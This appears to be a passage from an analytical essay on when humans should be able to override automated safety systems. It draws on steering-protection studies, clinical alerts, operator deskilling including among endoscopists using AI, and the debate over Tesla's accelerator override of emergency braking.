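The extra effort needed to override a soft limit, by itself, discourages good overrides along with bad ones. In signal detection terms, it raises the driver's threshold for overriding but doesn't change sensitivity, the driver's ability to tell when an override is warranted.

The driver in the example, with r = 0.9 and s = 0.2, has a sensitivity of 2.12. If the manufacturer makes the wheel stiff enough to halve the bad overrides to 10%, the good ones fall to 80%. Per 10,000 attempted lane changes, this avoids about 9 accidents but blocks about 19 more safe manoeuvres, so it is worthwhile if an accident is at least 2.1 times as bad as a blocked manoeuvre. Halving the bad overrides again, to 5%, reduces the good ones to 68% and is worthwhile only if an accident is nearly five times as bad. Each further increase in stiffness loses more good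 overrides for every accident it avoids.

Force is also a crude measure of a driver's certainty. Strong drivers can overcome the wheel's resistance more easily than weak ones, whether or not they are right, and a driver who has overlooked a car may feel as certain as one who has checked properly. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2008), in *Driver Support Functions under Resource-Limited Situations*, found that incorrect reasoning under uncertainty can make soft protection less effective. Drivers who misunderstand why the wheel has stiffened can convince themselves that they should push against it.

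Designers also require very different amounts of force to override the automation. In the traded-control condition of *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), an experiment on automated steering, a driver took full control by applying more than 0.2 newton metres, compared with 9.6 in Alzamili's system. The automation began to take control back once the driver's force had stayed below 0.2 newton metres for more than a second. Such a low threshold makes it easy to correct the automation but lets an accidental nudge switch it off. The experiment also tested haptic shared control, in which the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel all the time. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, explain that the purpose of shared control is to keep drivers involved so that they can catch the automation's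 errors. The driver can feel what the automation is doing before overruling it, which could improve judgement as well as raise the force needed to override.

Requiring extra force to override a protection is a poor way to prevent some errors. Inagaki distinguishes a mistake, in which the driver means to do the wrong thing, from a slip, in which the driver means to do one thing but does another. He recommends soft protection for lane changes because a computer cannot tell whether the driver has overlooked a car, thinks it is far enough away or is avoiding something ahead. But if a driver presses the accelerator hard in a car park, the computer can reasonably infer that the driver meant to brake, and he considers hard protection suitable. A stiffer pedal would help little, because a driver who thinks it is the brake will press harder when the car doesn't slow down.

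Delay can help where force does not, if the user has time to check again. In Alzamili's blind-spot test, the other car kept pace with the driver's, so waiting would have helped only if the driver had used the time to discover the danger. A doctor prescribing a drug usually has more time. *Health Information Technology in Healthcare Quality and Patient Safety* describes soft stops, which usually require only an acknowledgement, and hard stops, which may let a clinician continue after consulting a pharmacist or specialist. Consultation gives the clinician new information, so it could make overrides more accurate as well as less frequent.

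Hospital studies suggest that clinicians override far fewer alerts when overriding takes more effort. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts*, Bell, Garfield and colleagues (2018) observed prescribers on three English cardiology wards override 69% of 199 alerts. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* cites a system in which doctors had to telephone the laboratory to order a duplicate test, and they did so after only 3% of alerts. The alerts concerned different decisions, so the extra effort may not explain the whole difference. Neither percentage shows how many overrides were right. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a study of alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease, clinicians overrode more than half of the alerts. Their most common reasons included wanting to repeat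 the measurement or discuss the drug with the patient. These reasons are sensible, but clinicians who only wanted to close the alert could also have selected them.

Too much friction can also lead users to stop using the safety system. Infusion pumps, which deliver drugs into a patient's bloodstream, can check the programmed dose against a library of limits. According to *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, a clinician who meets a hard limit has to reprogram the infusion or stop using the dose-checking software. Clinicians can therefore bypass even a hard limit by not using the software, but they then lose its other checks too. In *Smart pumps improve medication safety but increase alert burden in neonatal care*, nurses ran 11–16% of infusions in a basic mode without these checks, apparently because the library lacked many of the fluids they used.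 A count of limit overrides would not include these infusions.

### What drivers will accept

Drivers can do the same with a car's safety system if it has an off switch, so their acceptance affects how many accidents it prevents. In the simulator studies described earlier, drivers accepted automatic braking but resisted a car that blocked their lane changes. They may have resisted because of surprise as much as the loss of control. Inagaki, Itoh and Nagai (2007) report in *Support by Warning or by Action* that participants accepted interventions the system started by itself as long as these could not surprise them. Inagaki and Itoh likewise found that participants did not always appreciate an intervention whose purpose they did not understand, even though it greatly reduced accidents.

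Later results make it less likely that drivers dislike being blocked in general. *Design of a Steering Protection System for Collision Avoidance in Lane-change* (Itoh and Inagaki, 2012) tested all three designs with a car in the driver's blind spot and found hard protection as acceptable as the other two. In Alzamili's experiment, drivers preferred hard protection for the hazards it could handle and soft protection for those it could not. They seem to have judged the systems largely by how well the systems worked.

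The 2007 and 2008 studies are therefore seriously limited, because the computer in them made no errors. Alzamili added hazards that the system could not detect, but did not test false alarms in an empty lane. With the figures above, hard protection would wrongly block about two lane changes for every one it blocked correctly. If only one attempt in 100,000 were dangerous, it would wrongly block about 2,100 for every correct one. Drivers who resisted a computer that was always right would be very unlikely to accept so many wrong blocks.

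Inagaki and Sheridan suggest soft protection as a way to overcome the resistance, since drivers can take their authority back. Soft protection is weaker, but it may then prevent more accidents in practice. With a break-off rate of 80%, it prevents more if fewer than four drivers leave hard protection on for every five who would leave soft protection on, assuming that drivers who switch protection off are no more or less dangerous than the rest.

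## How skill and reliability change over time

A manufacturer chooses between a soft and a hard limit before the car goes on sale, but the system's error rate and the users' skill keep changing afterwards. Engineers update the software, owners get used to the system, and new drivers buy the car second-hand. An override that prevented accidents in the first year can start to cause them later, even if the override itself stays the same.

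### One override over several years

Suppose users spoil one in 500 of the machine's correct actions (s = 0.002) with every version of the machine. The first version errs on 2% of demands, the second on 0.5%, and the third on 0.1%. The table shows the net failures the override prevents if users correct 70% or 30% of the machine's errors.

| Net failures prevented per 10,000 demands | Users correct 70% of errors | Users correct 30% of errors |
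|---|---|---|
| Machine errs 2% of the time | 120 | 40 |
| Machine errs 0.5% of the time | 15 | −5 |
| Machine errs 0.1% of the time | −13 | −17 |

If users keep their skill, the second version of the machine cuts the override's benefit from 120 to 15, because it leaves 50 errors to correct instead of 200 while users still spoil about 20 correct actions. If r also drops to 0.3, the benefit falls by another 20 and the override does slight harm. The better machine accounts for most of the decline, but the override would still be worth having if users had kept their skill.

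A decline in user skill does less harm if it happens once the machine is more reliable. The same drop in r adds 80 failures per 10,000 demands with the first machine, 20 with the second and 4 with the third. With the third machine, even users who corrected every error would do net harm, because they would correct 10 errors and cause 20. Override could do more good than harm there only if s were lower.

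### Why a backup operator loses practice

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) explained why r might fall as machines improve. Writing mainly about industrial process plants, she observed that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But operators learn to control a plant by controlling it, and they get less practice when the machine does it for them.

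Her example is moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, while a beginner overshoots and the output swings around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has only monitored the plant for a long time may handle it like a beginner. Such an operator will also find it hard to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction. Operators probably need more skill than usual when they take over, because something has already gone wrong.

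Knowledge fades too, since people recall best what they use often. Operators also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Those who ran a plant by hand would arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for how the plant was behaving, but someone who suddenly takes over from a machine has to act on much less information.

The loss of skill may not show for years. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on former manual operators, and that later generations could not be expected to have their skills. A company that measures r soon after automating a plant may therefore overestimate how well its future staff will do.

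### What airline pilots retain

Bainbridge's paper is mostly argument, but later researchers tested how well pilots fly without automation. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots through routine and abnormal flights in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots had an average of almost 18,000 hours of flying experience. Only two of them at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and the flight director off. (The flight director is a display that tells pilots which control inputs to make.)

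The pilots' hand-eye skills had lasted well. When they flew an arrival with both aids off, they strayed more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions, compared with 1 of 48 when the autopilot flew. The difference was not statistically significant.

The 16 pilots did much worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally tracks the route. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing approach, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot made none of the errors the researchers counted. Most could still operate the older navigation equipment, but they lost track of where they were and what came next.

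Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally identify them.

| Number of pilots out of 16 | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remarked that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
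| Strayed from the assigned altitude or heading, or triggered the stall warning | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost every pilot noticed each fault, so poor attention at that moment does not explain the results. To correct a fault, a pilot must also diagnose it and respond correctly in time, and many pilots failed at one of these steps. With the lagging altimeter, 12 pilots disregarded the flight director and followed the faulty instrument. The flight director was apparently still right, so these overrides were harmful. Weaker diagnostic skill can therefore raise s as well as lower r, so the fixed s in the trajectory above is somewhat optimistic.

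The experiment did not test the same pilots earlier or include a comparison group that flew without automation, so it cannot measure how much skill they had lost. All 16 said they had once received considerable training in the older navigation method, and none still practised it, so forgetting is a likely explanation. Casner and colleagues also cite a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer that tested people twice. After four months without flying, they had mostly kept their well-learned hand-eye skills, but their memory for procedures and similar cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly.

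The pilots' thoughts wandered from the flight 20% of the time with the autopilot on and 7% with both aids off. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). This fits the idea that pilots keep their skills by following what the automation does, but a correlation among 16 pilots is weak evidence of a cause.

### Endoscopists before and after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared the same 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres before and after they began using AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks suspected growths on the screen. A trial at the centres switched the AI on and off by date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

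In the three months before the doctors started using AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months after, the rate fell to 22.4% in the 648 examinations they did without AI. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Adjusting for patients' age and sex hardly changed the result. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that relying on AI made the doctors less motivated and less focused when they worked without it.

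*Brainrot* (2026) presents the decline as an established effect of AI and mentions that the examinations were randomly assigned, but the random assignment only determined which examinations used AI after its introduction. The decline was measured by comparing two periods, and other things changed between them. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but the researchers had no record of how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

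Even with the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Since trials generally find that AI raises detection, this suggests that the patients or the workload had changed, unless the loss of skill was large enough to outweigh the AI's help. Nearly two thirds of the drop in detection without AI came from the five women among the 19 doctors, whose rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which could be chance. Doctors or centres with unusually high rates in the first period would probably have come down somewhat anyway.

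*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which sums up the published criticism, adds that other measures did not fall significantly and argues that this is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. This objection is weaker than it looks. The average number of adenomas found per examination fell by about 20%, almost the same proportion as the detection rate, and the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. The number of advanced adenomas did not fall, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a large change.

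A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and counted those in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026).

| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
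|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection changed significantly between the first and last periods. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so the Polish effect may be temporary. Even a temporary effect would matter for overrides, because people who might have to overrule a machine are usually still using it.

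The Norwegian results don't rule out a modest loss. For experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were between 0.76 and 1.12 times the odds before, a range that overlaps the Polish estimate of 0.53 to 0.89. The experienced Norwegians also found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it. For the inexperienced doctors, about 17 months passed between the first and last periods, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss.

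*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed one Japanese centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. Detection without AI did not decline, and doctors who were good at it at the start improved. A letter about the study, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), argues that adenoma counts may miss important differences. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas and more than twice as many invasive cancers as doctors working with it. The letter suggests that AI draws attention to trivial growths, though the two groups of patients may also have differed in ways the matching missed. This comparison concerns performance while the AI is on, so it does not show that anyone lost skill.

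The evidence for skill loss among endoscopists is therefore suggestive but weak. The size of the Polish decline is still a useful guide. If r fell by the same proportion, about 21%, it would drop from 0.7 to 0.55. With a machine that errs on 0.5% of demands, the override would still prevent about 8 failures per 10,000 demands. The trajectory's fall to 0.3 is much steeper, so it probably has other causes too.

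### Watching for rare failures

People can also correct fewer errors because they have stopped looking for them. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students watched gauges and a map while keeping a simulated aircraft on target. Half had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and the students knew that it could fail and that their gauges were always accurate.

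Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The session lasted little more than an hour, which is too short for students to lose their skill at reading gauges. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them even though their gauges showed they were wrong.

They did this even though they believed the aid announced only about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Correcting people's beliefs about a machine's reliability may therefore have little effect on r if they have already stopped checking. The aid was still useful overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events and those without it to about 84.

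People seem to monitor an automated system less well when its reliability is constant. In the experiments reported in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 40 people flew a simulator while an automated system looked for malfunctions. They were substantially worse at noticing the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it switched between high and low every ten minutes.

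Bainbridge thought that even a highly motivated person could not keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happened on it. Alarms can take over the watching, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Requiring operators to write down readings doesn't solve the problem, because people can copy numbers without taking them in. She also advised against making the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it.

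### When only the hard errors remain

The share of errors that users correct can fall even if users remain equally skilled and attentive. Suppose the first machine's 200 errors per 10,000 demands include 150 that are easy to recognise, such as braking on an empty road, and 50 that are hard. Users correct 125 of the easy errors and 15 of the hard ones, so r is 0.7. If engineers then eliminate all the easy errors, the machine errs on 0.5% of demands and users still correct 15 of the remaining 50 errors. Now r is 0.3, and the override adds a net 5 failures per 10,000 demands.

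Engineers may well fix the obvious errors first, since users report them most. Automation can also hide a developing fault. Bainbridge describes controllers that compensate so well that the operator sees no trend until the fault is beyond control. She recommends that automatic systems fail obviously and monitor the variables they control for unusual movements.

A company that sees r fall should therefore find out which errors its users now miss before it pays for retraining. Practice can restore a forgotten skill, but if the machine's faults have become harder to notice, a better display may help more.

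### From trained users to the public

The averages also change when different people use the machine. Early users of a safety system may be test drivers or trained staff, while later ones include anyone who buys it. Suppose the machine errs on 0.5% of demands. The early users still correct 70% of its errors (r = 0.7) and spoil 0.2% of its correct actions (s = 0.002), while newcomers correct 30% and spoil 1%. Early users then prevent a net 15 or so failures per 10,000 demands, and newcomers cause a net 85 or so. Once newcomers face more than about 15% of demands, the override causes more failures than it prevents, even though no individual has become less skilled.

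If newcomers were worse only at correcting errors and still had s = 0.002, they could face up to about 75% of demands before this happened. So when a system spreads to the public, it is especially important to check how often new users interfere with correct actions. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that users' misunderstanding of what a system can do contributes significantly to harm, and recommends qualification standards for their understanding. A company can apply such standards to its staff more easily than to its customers.

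New users may also never acquire the skill that earlier ones brought with them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends Bainbridge's concern about later generations to people who learn their work with AI agents. *Brainrot* describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin with 52 novice software engineers. Those with access to generative AI understood the concepts less well and were worse at reading code and at debugging, the skill they would need to correct the AI's mistakes. This was especially true of those who used the AI passively.

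A survey that finds weaker skills among heavy users of AI cannot show whether heavy use weakened their skills or less skilled people chose to use it more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes that such one-time surveys do not establish a decline. To tell lost skill from a change in who uses the AI, a company has to follow the same people over time and test them on errors of the same difficulty.

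### What training can restore

Skill can also rise. Drivers in Muslim and Itoh's study had fewer collisions after each round of training, and the better endoscopists in Okumura's study improved while AI was in use around them. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but fast, accurate reactions require a realistic one. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than responses to particular faults.

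The pilot study supports that advice. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three faults than other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that the practice may have covered only a few familiar failures. They recommend more frequent practice of navigation and diagnosis, possibly on computer-based simulators. They also suggest training pilots to follow the automation more actively, but doubt whether people can do this for long with a system that seldom fails.

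AI assistants can be designed to leave more of the work to people. According to *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), earlier research shows that assistants that withhold direct answers can keep people from getting worse at working unaided, but has not shown that people become better at it than if they had never used AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told *Scientific American* that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

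For the machine that errs on 0.5% of demands, training has to raise r from 0.3 to about 0.4 for the override to break even, without making users much more likely to intervene when the machine is right. A course that raised r to 0.7 but also raised s from 0.002 to 0.005 would increase the net failures caused by the override from 5 to 15 per 10,000 demands. A simulator session with only machine failures could easily have this effect, because it teaches people to expect them.

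Bainbridge called it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, since their operators get so little practice at work. As the machine improves, training becomes more necessary but prevents fewer failures. Raising r from 0.3 to 0.7 prevents 80 failures per 10,000 demands with the first machine but only 4 with the third. Training may still be worth the money if a failure could be catastrophic. For failures that develop within seconds, Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response whatever the cost. If designers could not provide one and the harm from failure was unacceptable, she thought the process should not be built.

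### Why the answer can reverse more than once

A machine's error rate can rise as well as fall. A car that rarely makes errors on dry roads may make many more in snow, in a country with different road markings, or after a faulty software update. The table shows one possible history, again with s fixed at 0.002.

| Stage | Machine's error rate | Errors users correct | Net failures prevented per 10,000 demands |
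|---|---|---|---|
| First version, practised users | 2% | 70% | 120 |
| Better version, users out of practice | 0.5% | 30% | −5 |
| Same version, after training | 0.5% | 70% | 15 |
| Still better version | 0.1% | 70% | −13 |
| Same version in unfamiliar conditions | 1% | 50% | 30 |

The override switches between helpful and harmful four times, each time because the machine's error rate has crossed the break-even error rate. Better engineering lowers the machine's error rate, and unfamiliar conditions raise it. Lost practice raises the break-even rate, and training lowers it. These changes happen at different times, so a test of the override at one stage may give the wrong answer for the next.

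The last two stages can occur in the same week. If 5% of demands arise in the unfamiliar conditions, an override that is always available still does net harm. That share would have to be about 30% for it to be worthwhile. A manufacturer could do better by allowing the override only in those conditions, if the car can recognise them reliably.

The decision to allow or block override also affects the driver skill it depends on, because drivers who cannot override the car in ordinary conditions get no practice at it. If they then correct only 10% of its errors when it snows, the override adds a net 10 failures per 10,000 demands instead of preventing 30. A manufacturer that wants drivers to take over in snow has to give them another way to practise beforehand.

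## Cars and untrained drivers

Most car owners never practise overriding a safety system. The controls also have to suit everyone who borrows or hires the car. The car's software has to use pedal and steering inputs to determine whether the driver has seen something the sensors missed.

### How a car recognises an override

The UNECE rule on emergency braking in cars, Regulation No. 152, lets the driver override the system at any time "through a conscious action", such as steering or pressing the accelerator to the floor. A text from ICAT (2026), an Indian vehicle-testing centre, shows that India's standard uses the same wording. The action must indicate that the driver is aware of the emergency. When applying for approval, each manufacturer lists the actions it accepts.

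No sensor in these systems measures awareness, so manufacturers use thresholds instead. BEA-TT, the French office that investigates land-transport accidents, published the thresholds for a Tesla Model 3 in its *Rapport d’enquête technique sur l’accident d’un véhicule électrique* (2024).

| Control | What cancels the automatic braking |
|---|---|
| Accelerator | Pressed more than 90% of the way, or more than 50% above its position when the braking began |
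| Steering wheel | Turned faster than 200 degrees a second, or more than 50 degrees from its position when the braking began |
| Brake pedal | Released at least half a second after the braking began |

These thresholds stop a foot resting on the accelerator from cancelling the brakes, but they don't help when a driver presses the wrong pedal. A driver who hits the accelerator while trying to brake hard will press it to the floor. That driver passes the 90% mark more reliably than one who has seen that the road is clear and wants to carry on gently. Raising the threshold would mostly block the driver who has seen that the road is clear.

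### A needless stop that ended in a fatal crash

On the evening of 11 December 2021, a taxi driver was taking his family to dinner in Paris in a Model 3. He was 57, had held a licence since 1983 and had driven taxis since the 1990s, but he had been authorised to drive this car for only about three months. He was driving manually at just under 20 km/h when the emergency braking came on. BEA-TT found no obstacle that could explain the braking and concluded that it was probably a false alarm.

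The emergency braking lasted 0.29 seconds. The accelerator was 29% pressed about half a second before the braking began and 96% pressed less than half a second after it began. BEA-TT thinks the driver mistook the jolt for regenerative braking, which slows an electric car when the driver eases off the accelerator, and pressed harder to keep the car moving. Pressing harder cancelled the emergency braking and brought the motor to full power. He panicked and kept his foot down for about 20 seconds. The car killed a cyclist at 118 km/h and then hit street furniture at 140 km/h, injuring around twenty people. The driver described a sudden acceleration he had not asked for, but the recorded data fit a pressed accelerator better than a technical fault.

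If the braking was a false alarm, the driver was right to want it to stop. The break-even condition derived earlier has no place for what happened next, because it assumes that an override at worst leaves an automation error as it was. Here it replaced a needless stop with a death. To allow for this, let w be the share of the automation's errors that an override makes worse, and W the extra harm each time. The override then helps when

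arH > (1 − a)sK + awW.

Even a tiny w can make the override do more harm than good. Suppose that drivers use the accelerator to cancel 9,000 out of 10,000 needless stops, and that one of these presses leads to a runaway car and a crash. If the crash does more than 9,000 times the harm of a needless stop, drivers would have been better off without the accelerator override, even before counting any real emergencies in which they cancelled the brakes.

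### The dispute over the accelerator

BEA-TT asked Tesla to stop the accelerator from cancelling emergency braking. It also asked the French vehicle regulator to propose that the UN rule no longer let drivers interrupt the braking at all. It argues that the system brakes only when a collision is imminent, and that a person needs about a second to detect a danger, identify it, decide and act. Accelerating towards an obstacle, unlike steering or braking, does not normally help avoid a collision. This reasoning supports the request to Tesla better than the proposed change to the UN rule, since BEA-TT itself says it would rather keep steering and braking as ways to interrupt the system.

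Tesla (2025) replied that drivers would then be unable to interrupt automatic braking triggered by a false alarm when another car is close behind, and that above 70 km/h a rear-end collision could injure or kill. It added that Regulation No. 152 forbids such a design. The safety objection is serious, though it concerns speeds far above those at which the Paris car braked. The legal objection is weaker, because the clauses Tesla quotes require some means of interrupting the braking and mention the accelerator only as an example.

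The regulator, DGEC (2025), refused to propose abolishing the override because it believes a safety system must not prevent a driver from controlling the car by conscious actions. It wanted the rule to define awareness more precisely and to require that the driver be aware of both the emergency and the automatic braking. By that standard, the Paris driver's press should not have counted as an override.

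One way to put this into practice would be for the car to ignore a new press during the first second of braking. If people need about a second to understand what the car is doing, a press within half a second is unlikely to be a considered response to the braking. After one second of hard braking, a car travelling at 20 km/h would have stopped, while a car at 120 km/h would have slowed by roughly 30 km/h before its driver could intervene. The delay would make some good overrides come too late, for instance by a driver who had already seen a lorry closing in from behind, so it might have to shrink as speed rises.

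The question has since moved to the UN working party on automated vehicles. In September 2025, France told the working party about the crash and hundreds of reports of false braking, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Improving AEBS Reliability* (2025). The carmakers' international association answered that pressing the accelerator is one way to suppress unwanted braking, and doubted that the rule was the main cause of a crash at 140 km/h in a city. The working party agreed in January 2026 to set up a new group on emergency braking, which first met in April. The group plans to produce a draft regulation in January 2028 and formally submit it in September 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *AEBS2 informal group status report to GRVA*. Until a change takes effect, a hard press on the accelerator remains an acceptable override.

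### When a hard press counts as a mistake

Another UN regulation, No. 175 on acceleration control for pedal error, treats the same press of the accelerator as a mistake. It covers cars that detect an obstacle directly in front of or behind them and limit the engine's response when the driver suddenly accelerates. According to the Asia Business Daily, the Korean version is at the same technical level as the international one and covers a stationary car with a wall or stopped vehicle 1 to 1.5 metres away.

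The two rules can both be reasonable because drivers tend to floor the accelerator for different reasons in the two situations. In an invented example, drivers facing a wall from a standstill floor it by mistake once in 100,000 starts and on purpose once in a million, so 91% of hard presses are mistakes. On a motorway, they floor it on purpose once in 1,000 occasions and by mistake once in a million, so only 0.1% are mistakes. A car can measure its speed and its distance to the wall, which are better evidence of the driver's intention than the force on the pedal. Blocking the accelerator beside a wall also does little harm, since a driver who did want to accelerate is only briefly delayed. Inagaki's case for hard protection against slips in car parks rests on the same asymmetry.

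Real pedal errors often happen in car parks and driveways. BEA-TT summarises an NHTSA review of just over 200 crashes in which Tesla drivers reported sudden unintended acceleration. The cars had responded to the pedals as designed. Of these crashes, 86% happened in car parks, driveways and similar places, and nearly all were over within three seconds of the start of the acceleration.

Older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, according to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*. According to the copy of that report on Global Issues (2024), seven out of eight pedal errors in British crash data involve automatics, and drivers over 75 would soon make up more than 9% of Japan's total. If the factor of eight applied per driver to exactly this group, they would make about 44% of the errors, so a rule requiring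 the device only in their cars would miss more than half.

The current rules go by the type of car instead of the driver's age:

| Rule | Applies to | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 175 | Automatic passenger cars at first; 2025 amendments widened the range of vehicles and added creeping cars | In force since 23 June 2025; each country decides whether to make the device compulsory |
| Japan | Automatic passenger cars | Compulsory from 1 September 2028, and for imports from 1 September 2029 |
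| South Korea | New cars | Compulsory from 2029 |

The United Nations treaty record gives the date and the 59 parties for the UN regulation, and EVKX's *Pedal Misapplication Prevention* describes the 2025 amendments. SoraNews24 (2025) reported that Japan's transport ministry announced the dates for Japan's requirement on 17 June 2025. According to VOI, most recent Japanese cars already have the device, so the requirement may change little about new cars. It would not have helped in Paris, where the car was already moving at almost 20 km/h with nothing close in front of it.

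### What crash records reveal about automatic braking

The largest study of emergency braking on real roads is *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) by PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and NHTSA. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from model years 2015 to 2023 with police crash reports from 16 American states. It accounted for how much people drove by using quasi-induced exposure, which compares crashes a feature could affect with crashes it should not affect.

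Cars with emergency braking ran into the vehicle in front 49.1% less often than cars without it. For crashes with moderate or worse injuries, the reduction was 55.3%. Newer systems reduced crashes by 53% and older ones by 44%, so the newer systems eliminated about a sixth of the crashes that still happened with the older ones. Braking designed to detect pedestrians and cyclists cut injury crashes involving them by only 8.5%. A car therefore has no single error rate a, and any break-even calculation has to treat a stopped car and a pedestrian as different kinds of demand.

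The 49.1% is not a measurement of a. All the cars with emergency braking also had a collision warning, so some of the benefit came from drivers who heard it and braked. PARTS also knew only whether a car had left the factory with the system, not whether it was on at the time of the crash. Quite different systems and drivers could produce the same result:

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
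| System switched on | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| Crashes it would prevent if nobody interfered | 49% | 60% | 70% |
| Of these, crashes that happen because the driver cancels the braking | 0% | 9% | 30% |
| Crashes prevented | 49% | 49% | 49% |

The total could therefore be the same whether harmful overrides are absent or common. The rate of correct overrides is also unknown, because police records, like other accident reports, leave out successful corrections.

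PARTS also did not compare cars whose drivers can cancel the braking with otherwise identical cars whose drivers cannot, so the 49.1% does not support a manufacturer's case for the accelerator override.

Automatic emergency braking will probably improve most in the dark, where drivers are least able to correct it. A new American standard for 2029 includes tests in the dark. Carmakers at a workshop in March 2026 still called it a "huge challenge", according to DVN (2026), and were worried about cases such as driving at high speed with only headlamps for light.

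### Counting false alarms

The data on false alarms are much poorer. The Connexion's *French driving updates* reports that eleven motorists filed complaints about cars braking with nothing in the way, one of them on a motorway at around 100 km/h. In a separate case, a passenger died after a car braked suddenly on a motorway, and a court convicted the driver of involuntary manslaughter (The Connexion's *‘120km/h to zero in seconds’*). The French transport ministry now collects reports on an online form.

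Such reports show that false alarms happen and can be dangerous, but not how often they happen. If one driver in ten reports a false alarm, 500 reports represent 5,000 false alarms, but if only one in 1,000 does, they represent 500,000. Drivers who cancelled the braking at once may be the least likely to complain, so the reports may miss the overrides that count towards r. According to IHS Markit, the American carmakers' trade association also said that NHTSA, the regulator, lacked comprehensive data to show that false positives are rare, and asked it to estimate how many rear-end collisions the new standard would cause.

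Official tests do not fill the gap. BEA-TT notes that Euro NCAP, the consumer body that awards safety stars, tests whether a car detects a danger and reacts, but not whether it reacts when there is no danger. The UN rule in force when the Paris car was approved did include a test for false reactions, but in that test the car drove between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart, whereas the lane in Paris was 4 metres wide.

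Better recorders would help. The UN rule on event data recorders requires a car to save the state of its emergency braking only twice a second, for up to five seconds before a crash. Braking as brief as that in Paris would fall between two samples about 42% of the time, and in that crash it came too early to fall within the five seconds. BEA-TT wants ten samples a second over a longer period, and DGEC agreed to propose an amendment. But a recorder that stores data only after a crash will still miss successful overrides. To estimate r and s, a manufacturer would have to save a few seconds around every activation, as some lorry fleets already do, and then decide in each case whether the danger was real.

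*Improving AEBS Validation Through Objective Intervention Classification Leveraging the Prediction Divergence Principle* (Betschinske and Peters, 2025) addresses the difficult task of separating false activations from justified ones. In a pure simulation, an engineer can run the same scene with and without the braking and compare the results, but a recorded drive happened only once. The driver may have braked or steered during it, so the absence of a collision does not prove that there was no danger.

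### How quickly and how well people take over

In automated driving, the car steers and brakes for long stretches, and the driver has to notice when it goes wrong. Researchers usually measure the time from a request to take over, or from the failure itself, to the driver's first steering or braking. They judge the quality of the takeover by measures such as how hard the driver brakes, how far the car strays from its lane, how close it comes to an obstacle, and whether it crashes.

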